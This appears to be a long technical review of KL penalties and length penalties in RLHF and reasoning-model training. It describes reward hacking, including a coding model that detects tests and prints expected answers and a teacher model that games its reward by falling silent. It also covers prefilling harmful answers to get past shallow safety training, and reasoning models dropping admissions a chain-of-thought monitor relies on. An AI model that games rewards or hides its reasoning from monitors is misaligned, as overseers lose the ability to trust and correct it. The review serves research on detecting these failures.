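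The long-run trend should have changed little. A 20% fall in the latest horizons reverses an earlier rise of 25%, which is about a third of a doubling. Growth from three seconds, a plausible horizon for GPT-2 in 2019, to 12 hours takes nearly 14 doublings, so the extra third would make the average doubling time look only 2% or 3% too short. The penalty also tends to lower weak models' horizons, which would add slightly to this error. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times, doubling times also changed by less than 10%, even when the horizons changed a great deal.

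Claims about recent acceleration are more vulnerable to this error because they depend on only a few doublings among the strongest models, whose estimated horizons the penalty raised most. The error made progress look faster than it was. With a seven-month doubling time, overestimating horizons by a third of a doubling makes models appear to reach a given horizon about two months early.

Some of the evidence used in forecasts did not depend on the curve. Two days after the correction, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that horizons on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. She noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. A slope penalty can't change those counts, though errors in the human completion times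 can change which tasks count as longer than eight hours.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented newer evaluations of public models, including time horizons, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The 20% error that METR corrected in March doesn't show how accurate later estimates are, because a slope penalty's effect depends on how far a model's horizon is from the tasks used to fit its curve.

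## How does the KL penalty alter the preferences a trained model shows?

The KL penalty in RLHF changes the model itself, unlike METR's slope penalty, and can make the trained model's answers a poor guide to what the human raters preferred.

### The model that training aims for

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training maximises

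average of r(y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible model is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short proof. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), so the objective equals β times the average of

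r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π(y)

The first two terms add up to log π*(y) + log Z, which makes the objective β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is largest when π = π*.

Z cancels when we compare two answers, A and B:

log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

The log-odds in the trained model are therefore the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β.

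Developers usually fit the reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward difference is log(60/40), or about 0.405.

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model gives A 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability of A to about 14%, well below 60%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, which raises the probability to 86.5%, well above 60%.

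| Reference model's probability of A | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, and a weak one exaggerates the majority's preference. A β of about 0.16 would give 60% in the first row but 93% in the second, so no single β can match the raters on every question.

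Real answers are long, and a model can express the same view in many ways. If every wording of a view earns the same reward, the formula also applies to the view's total probability across all its wordings.

### Does the penalty cause the distortion or limit it?

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the KL penalty for exaggerating majority views. They note that developers typically set β, the penalty's weight, between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model is equally likely to give either, a model trained with a β of 0.1 would give the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

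However, removing the KL penalty would make this collapse worse. Xiao and colleagues point out that without regularization, the best model would give the majority's answer every time, even if the majority were only 51%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, not to the KL penalty, which works against that goal.

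The two accounts are compatible, because the KL penalty combines two terms:

−β × KL(π‖π_ref) = β × entropy of π + β × average of log π_ref(y)

The KL penalty, weighted by β, combines an entropy bonus with a term that pulls the model towards answers to which the reference model gives high probability. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. An entropy bonus with a weight of 1 is exactly strong enough to reproduce the raters' proportions, but a typical β is smaller, so the bonus is too weak. Lowering β weakens the pull towards the reference model but also reduces the entropy bonus.

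Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the KL penalty's entropy and reference terms separately. With an entropy weight of 1 and a reference weight of 0.1, the model in the example gives A a probability of about 55%, much closer to the raters' 60%.

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, though, the method worked best with an entropy weight between β and 1. One possible reason is that some disagreement between raters is noise. Raters disagreed about 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and other researchers attribute much of that to random error. If the 40% who chose B did so by mistake, a small β gives a better result because it works like a majority vote, making the model answer A nearly always instead of reproducing the 60:40 split.

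*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because any answer with a nonzero probability in the reference model also has a nonzero probability in the best trained model. This is true, but a minority answer's probability could still fall to 0.0001%.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

If the reference model almost never gives a particular answer, the trained model may almost never give it either, even if most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. For example, suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.1% and 90% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, the trained model gives A a probability of only about 0.9%.

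Xiao and colleagues measured how common such imbalances are by sampling two responses to each prompt and calculating how the reference model divided its probability between them. The split was very often close to 0:100, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is the main reason, since every extra token lowers the probability of a response. Some of the imbalance therefore comes from differences in length and has little to do with opinions.

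Replacing the KL divergence with another member of its family, the f-divergences, doesn't remove the reference model's influence. The exponential in the formula becomes a different function of the reward, but it is still multiplied by π_ref(y).

Xiao and colleagues instead looked for a bonus that makes the trained model's probabilities match the preferences encoded in the reward model. They proved that it must be −log π(y), apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of this bonus is the entropy, so the method is equivalent to RLHF with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. At the optimum, r(y) − log π(y) is the same for every answer. In the example, this holds when log π(A) − log π(B) is 0.405, which gives A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40%.

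In practice, the method produced unreadable text. In one case, the model answered with the word "thank" over and over. The method's perplexity for OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and an entropy bonus encourages the model to spread its probability over them, which the reference model had been preventing.

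The conditional version of the method therefore uses the reference model as a filter. Responses that the reference model considers likely enough get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues measured the average KL divergence between the trained model's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's, so zero would be a perfect match:

| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Conditional preference matching, best threshold |
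|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The method helped in every setting, but the 29% and 41% improvements the paper highlights are the largest for each model. The remaining mismatch is large, since every value in the table is well above the 0.37 nats for the coin that shifts to 90% heads. Because Xiao and colleagues divided the learned reward by β before comparing, these figures measure the reference model's influence but not the exaggeration of majority preferences.

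The method also had side effects. At the settings in the table, responses were at least about twice as long as under standard RLHF. Their entropy was lower despite the method's entropy bonus, perhaps because the model concentrated on responses that passed the filter.

### When several answers are equally good

In many reasoning tasks, every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Because any two correct answers earn the same reward, the best trained model keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this is true for every penalty strength β. If the reference model uses one valid method of proof 99 times as often as another, so does the best trained model.

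When β is small, even a slight difference in reward can strongly affect which answers a trained model prefers. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that the reference model considers equally good. A trained model's lack of variety can therefore be the correct solution to the training problem rather than a sign that training failed.

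GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s should stay the same as in the original model. So unless the original model hardly ever produced 2, the training process itself must have caused some of the collapse.

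Their remedy changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. It picks one good answer, z, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The bonus for an unusual answer exactly cancels the reference model's preference against it. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward.

Giving equal probability to answers that pass the threshold increases diversity, but it doesn't match the raters' preferences. If raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and both pass, the best model gives each answer half the time.

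### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as describing intended behaviour. Bayesian inference multiplies prior odds by the strength of new evidence. Here the reference model supplies the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence from the reward.

In the example with β = 1, the prior odds for A are 1 to 9 and the evidence favours A by 1.5 to 1, so the posterior odds are 1 to 6, or 14%. This is the right answer to the question of how far weak evidence should move someone who was fairly confident in B. With β = 0.1, the update is as large as it would be for ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength.

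The prior is useful for fluency, as the failure of unconditional preference matching shows. It also makes sense for factual questions, because the reference model may contain information that the raters lack. It is harder to defend on matters of taste or politics. If 60% of people prefer A, that figure isn't evidence about a correct answer, and there is no obvious reason to combine it with how often A's wording appeared in the reference model's training text.

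The choice of reference model is therefore partly a choice about values. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the optimum when developers use several reference models at once. It is the same as the optimum for a single reference model made by averaging their log-probabilities and renormalizing. If two equally weighted reference models give A probabilities of 10% and 50% over B, the combined prior for A is 25%.

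Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian interpretation also offers little guidance on how large β should be. They add that the raters are often contractors from one or two regions, who may not represent the wider population. A model that matched its raters' preferences perfectly could therefore still misrepresent those of the wider population.

### Recovering the reward from the trained model

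Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward that training must have used:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, uses this relationship to train on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. The first term on the right is DPO's implicit reward, which depends on how much training changed an answer's probability, not on how high that probability is now.

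In principle, auditors can use this to correct for the reference model. In the example with β = 0.1, training moved the log-odds of A from −2.20 to 1.86. Multiplying the change by β gives 0.405, the reward difference for a 60:40 preference. But auditors need both β and the reference model, and outsiders often have neither. If the model had been trained with β = 1 and an auditor wrongly assumed an evenly split reference model, they would conclude that only 14% of raters preferred A. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability.

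A model's implicit reward can also favour one answer while the model usually gives the other. If training raises the probability of A from 10% to 14%, the implicit reward is higher for A than for B, but the model still answers B 86% of the time.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They used ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the raters' preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Most of the open models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models scored between 40% and 42%, and between 53% and 54% after adjusting for length.

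The reference model's influence on the optimum explains only part of this shortfall. Chen and colleagues also calculated what perfect training would have achieved. Without the length adjustment, the median estimates for the four models were between 93% and 99%, so most of the shortfall arose because training stopped far from the optimum.

The DPO loss helps to explain why. For each pair it is

−log σ(β × change in the log-odds of the preferred response)

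The DPO loss on a pair of responses starts at log 2, or 0.693. If the reference model favours the wrong response by 9 to 1 and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.589 before the trained model ranks the pair correctly. With long responses, the reference model's log-odds can easily favour the wrong response by 50, and then the loss must fall to 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO and stopped at the lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

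The auditor's correction is also limited, because it assumes that training reached the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. If training stops early, the change in log-odds reflects how long training lasted as well as what the raters preferred.

### Do studies of models' values allow for the reference model?

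Many studies compare a finished model's answers with opinion polls. If the two differ, the comparison can't show whether the raters, the reference model or the value of β caused the difference.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances repeatedly during training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The next stage, preference training, changed the models' stances much less. It normally uses the fine-tuned model as its reference model.

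Bhatia and colleagues also compared three methods of preference training. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and DPO both use a reference model, while SimPO doesn't. On climate change, the average probability of a supportive answer rose by 20 percentage points with PPO, 1 point with DPO and 27 points with SimPO. SimPO also produced the largest increase in support on immigration and abortion. The paper describes all these changes as minimal, although 27 points is not small. SimPO's larger increases are what we would expect if the reference model limited the changes with PPO and DPO, but the methods differ in other ways too.

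They attribute the small changes to the training data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually expressed nearly the same values. The formula for the optimum supports this explanation, because two stances with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model at any β. So the reference model matters most on questions where the raters' choices contain no information about values.

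Bhatia and colleagues account for the reference model only by measuring each model before and after preference training. They don't use β or the change in log-odds to estimate what the preference data alone would have implied.

The reward model can carry a similar bias, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares ten leading reward models and finds consistent differences in values between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data, and the researchers traced the differences to the log-probabilities of the pretrained models. A language model that matched such a reward model perfectly would still reproduce some of the values of the pretrained model from which the reward model was built.

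## Does a small KL divergence show that a model has not gamed its reward?

Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Researchers also report the KL divergence from the reference model as a measure of how hard a model has optimised its reward. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this divergence an "optimization distance". A small value seems reassuring because a reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, and a model that differs little from the reference model should still produce such text.

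A small value does guarantee some things. If the reference model never gives a certain response, then a model at a finite KL divergence from it never does either, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, add a limit on how much more common reward hacks can become:

change in the probability of a hack ≤ √(KL/2)

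This limit is loose. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and one of 2 nats allows any change.

### A rare exploit

Suppose a coding model can pass its tests by detecting them and printing the expected answers. The reference model does this once in a million responses. After training, the model does it in 1% of responses, and all other responses keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is

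0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

The exploit is now 10,000 times as common, but the divergence is less than a quarter of the 0.37 nats for the coin that shifts to 90% heads. A model that goes from starting 50% of its replies with "Sure" to starting 70% that way also has a divergence of 0.082 nats. The exploit adds so little because the KL formula takes the logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.2, and weights it by the exploit's 1% share of the trained model's responses.

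### True reward at the same KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true performance changes with KL. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, then trained a language model to score well on the proxies. As the KL divergence grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation. A simple curve fitted the gold score well:

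gold score = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small difference in a/b can move the peak a long way. The peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats if a/b is 2, and 55 nats if it is 3. A KL divergence of 20 nats would be far past the peak in the first case and well before it in the second. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits DPO and similar methods.

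KL divergences aren't comparable between optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces a divergence of only about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. At equal KL, runs with a penalty had the same gold score as runs without one, but a higher proxy score. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. A developer who chose between two runs at the same KL by proxy score would therefore have picked the penalised run, with no gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

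### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask how much reward a model can gain while its KL divergence from the reference model stays very small. They treat the reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the reference model. The reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise.

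If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, that model may be no more useful than the reference model. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

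If the tail is light, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best model's true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

The proof for heavy tails generalises the rare exploit. Suppose the reference model's average reward is zero. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of rewards above t to 10/t. The average reward is then at least about 10, because (10/t) × t = 10. The KL divergence is at most about

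(10/t) × log(1/probability of a reward above t under the reference model)

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the divergence doesn't shrink:

| Threshold t | Responses above t after training | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if the tail is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
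| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. One model's scores for random tokens were approximately normally distributed, and so light-tailed. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, also gave approximately normal scores to text from a Llama chat model, but it was unclear whether its scores for random tokens were light-tailed. Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average response, but the Llama model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

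These results are consistent with light tails, but a stronger search could still find worse exploits. Ordinary overoptimisation can also occur when tails are light. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it occurs because errors aren't independent of true value, since whatever earns an undeserved score may also make a response worse.

Other sources of reward could also have heavy tails, as financial returns do. An agent that trades shares for profit would therefore be at risk of gaming its reward despite a small KL divergence. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no more incentive to avoid a very large loss than one at the bottom of the range.

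The theorem shows that these models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to make both reward and KL grow. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a target, because once hacks have very high rewards, making them more extreme increases reward more than making the other responses good.

Catastrophic Goodhart can't happen with a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0, because using an exploit in 1% of responses can raise the average reward by at most 0.01. But the model could still learn to use the exploit in every response. If the original model used it once in a million responses, the KL divergence would be log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. At a penalty weight of 0.001, this would subtract only 0.014 from the reward, so the model would gain almost a full point on a problem it couldn't solve without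 the exploit.

### Distances that count rare changes more heavily

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the probability ratio itself, minus 1, instead of its logarithm. It easily separates the two changes that KL rates as equal:

| Change | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 100 |
| "Sure" rises from 50% to 70% | 0.082 | 0.16 |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on this distance. They assume that the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. If each reward's improvement is in units of its standard deviation under the reference model, then

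true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With r = 0.8, the formula guarantees no true improvement until the model with the exploit raises its proxy reward by 6 standard deviations. For the model that says "Sure" more often, the threshold is only 0.24 standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that two models reach, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference controller's actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The reference controller's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. With a penalty, the results were:

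| Distance | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|
| KL | −73.4 | −48.9 |
| χ² | −74.8 | −47.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from including the situations, and χ² added little. In a chatbot test, where each response is a single action and including the situations makes no difference, χ² raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94 and KL raised it to 16.81. That gap of 0.13 is small, since the KL result varied by 0.27 between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at its best penalty weight, which a developer couldn't identify without knowing the true reward.

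The Rényi divergence is a related family of distances. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), which is 4.6 nats for the exploit. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the Rényi divergence limits the gain in reward for a class of heavy tails, though the class excludes power laws such as 1/t³. They also raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to give them heavy tails. A stronger reward model's rating of the responses rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. Part of this benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because they used the same penalty weight throughout and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL at orders above 1.

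### Where in the response does the change happen?

A single KL figure for a whole response doesn't show which tokens changed. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The divergence was much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that safety training can take a shortcut by changing little more than the opening of a response. Making the Llama-2-7B base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. Supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised the safety-trained chat models' rate from near zero to over 50%.

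*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes this pattern as typical of current models, and moves most of the change to a short assessment of the request before the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports high divergence throughout their responses to harmful requests but low divergence on general tasks. Developers may therefore want a large KL divergence on harmful requests.

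Cohen and colleagues found that a model can also use an early change to game its reward. They trained a model to play a teacher, with the open model Mixtral as both the reference model and the student. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a total KL budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher used much of the budget early in the conversation to switch to silence. Staying silent then added almost nothing to the KL divergence, because Mixtral assigns a high probability to a silent teacher remaining silent. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time.

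When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total KL budget fixed, the model was silent at least as often, although the KL per token was lower. They therefore recommend tracking total KL. They also doubt that the reference model is a good standard for human behaviour. Ten nats correspond to something Mixtral would do about once in 22,000 conversations, and they think that real teachers in its training data did this far less often.

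### Estimating KL from samples

An exact KL would require a sum over every possible response, so developers sample responses from the trained model and average a formula over them. Let r be a response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model. The usual formulas, k1, k2 and k3, give these values in the exploit example:

| Estimator | Ordinary response | Exploit | True average |
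|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = −log r | −0.010 | 9.21 | 0.082 |
| k2 = ½(log r)² | 0.00005 | 42.4 | 0.424 |
| k3 = r − 1 − log r | 0.00005 | 8.21 | 0.082 |

On average, k1 and k3 are correct, while k2 is five times too high in this example. Developers often prefer k3 to k1 because it usually varies less between samples. All three miss any exploit that isn't in the sample. A batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, in which case k1 is −0.010 and k2 and k3 are almost zero.

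Training also needs the gradient of the KL divergence, which shows how to change the model's weights to reduce it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a formula that correctly estimates the divergence can give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the formula's value on each response and which responses the model produces. Software that only differentiates the formula misses the second effect.

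For k1, the gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. For k3, the software computes the gradient of the reversed divergence, from the reference model to the trained one. k2 gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong. In multi-token responses, token-by-token penalties also ignore how an early token affects later ones.

The reversal matters for rare exploits because the reversed penalty takes almost no account of how rare they were under the reference model. In the example, the correct KL has a slope of 9.2 with respect to the exploit's probability, and the reversed KL has a slope of 1.0. If the exploit had a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model, the correct slope would be 23, but the reversed slope would still be 1.0.

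This affects GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, because its standard version differentiates k3. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems with different versions of the penalty. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the right slope when a model trains on its own fresh responses. Training with this version was stable, and the models did better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Differentiating k1 made training unstable, and subtracting k3 from the reward made it collapse. GRPO's version was stable despite its bias.

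*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found the k3 estimator of KL divergence much less stable than the k2 estimator in diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. The same penalty weight can therefore restrain the model to very different degrees in two training runs.

### Do reasoning models still train with a KL term?

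Most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reasoning models often train on verifiable rewards instead, where a program checks the answer or runs the code. *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026) notes that this training often uses little or no KL term. That describes published methods, and companies may train unreleased models differently.

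Without the KL term, the training objective no longer refers to the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the model may then forget much of what it could do. Other methods may restrain reward hacking better than KL does. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from favouring solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. It also found that the reward stayed more accurate when the researchers periodically reset the reference model. After a reset to the current model, the measured KL restarts from zero and leaves out all earlier changes.

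A small KL term may restrain the model very little. Moya and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of training that starts from the reference model,

KL ≤ (increase in the pass rate)/(penalty weight)

If the pass rate rises from 40% to 90% and the penalty weight is 0.001, the limit on the KL divergence is 500 nats. The penalty also restrains change in every direction, so if a model has become more honest than its reference model, the penalty pulls it back towards hacking more often.

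Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can reliably detect hacks from the training record alone, even if the record includes every reward and probability. The record would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were hacks that the checker missed. Reliable detection therefore requires checking accepted answers independently. In the exploit example, a careful check of 300 randomly chosen accepted answers would have at least a 95% chance of finding the exploit that added only 0.08 nats.

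## Do length penalties make written reasoning less informative to a monitor?

A chain of thought can reveal reasons that the answer doesn't show. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks and look for reward hacking. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs, and it worked even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini.

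Developers pay for every token of a model's written reasoning, so some train models to write less. A length penalty does not depend on what the reasoning contains, but it could still remove the parts that a monitor needs. Researchers who have tested this disagree about whether it does, partly because they use different measures.

### Why developers shorten reasoning

Reinforcement learning on maths or code usually rewards only the final answer. A correct answer gets the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, so models can come to use thousands of tokens. This requires more computation, slows replies and raises carbon emissions, according to *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025). Even a large company might have to run its models at a loss to match a competitor.

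Much of this reasoning is unnecessary for getting the right answer. Arora and Zanette trained two small reasoning models with a length penalty for just 100 steps. The larger one, with seven billion parameters, then used half as many tokens while losing less than 5% of its accuracy. It used 65% fewer tokens on grade-school problems but only 16% fewer on a competition for strong secondary-school students, where its accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Very long reasoning can also reduce accuracy, which on maths and code sometimes peaks at an intermediate length.

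A length penalty could remove text that matters for safety, because the accuracy reward only discourages a model from deleting steps it needs to get the answer right. If the model leaned towards option C because the user seemed to want C, it can delete the sentence admitting this and use twenty fewer tokens without losing any accuracy reward. Training problems in maths rarely contain anything to admit, so the penalty doesn't directly reward concealment. But a habit of leaving out whatever isn't needed for the answer could carry over to situations where the omitted sentence matters.

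### Four formulas for charging by length

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three published methods. In the formulas below, "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The first method, ThinkPrune, sets a hard limit of L tokens and cuts off anything longer before scoring it:

reward = correct, judged on the first L tokens only

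The second puts a target length in the prompt and charges for missing it in either direction:

reward = correct − α × |target − length|

This method was originally named L1, but it is unrelated to the L1 penalty in sparse dictionaries, so "target method" is a less confusing name here.

The third, the group length penalty, samples several responses to the same problem and compares their lengths:

λ = ½ − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

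reward = correct + β × λ for a right answer

reward = β × (λ or 0, whichever is lower) for a wrong answer

Arora and Zanette's own formula also compares responses to the same problem, but it applies only to right answers:

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean)/standard deviation))

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct responses, and the logistic function σ keeps the charge between 0 and α.

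The table compares four length-penalty formulas on five hypothetical responses from a model to the same problem: a hard limit of 1,200 tokens, a target of 1,000 tokens with α = 0.0005, a group penalty with β = 0.4, and Arora and Zanette's formula with α = 0.4.

| Response | Hard limit | Target | Group penalty | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.91 |
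| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Correct, 1,600 tokens | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,600 tokens | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

The hard limit does not reward a model for shortening a response that already fits, such as one that finishes in 1,000 tokens.

The target method would favor lengthening the 400-token response. It shortens reasoning only when the target is below the model's usual length, but then the penalty can be very large. With these settings, a correct response that misses the target by more than 2,000 tokens scores worse than a wrong one that hits it.

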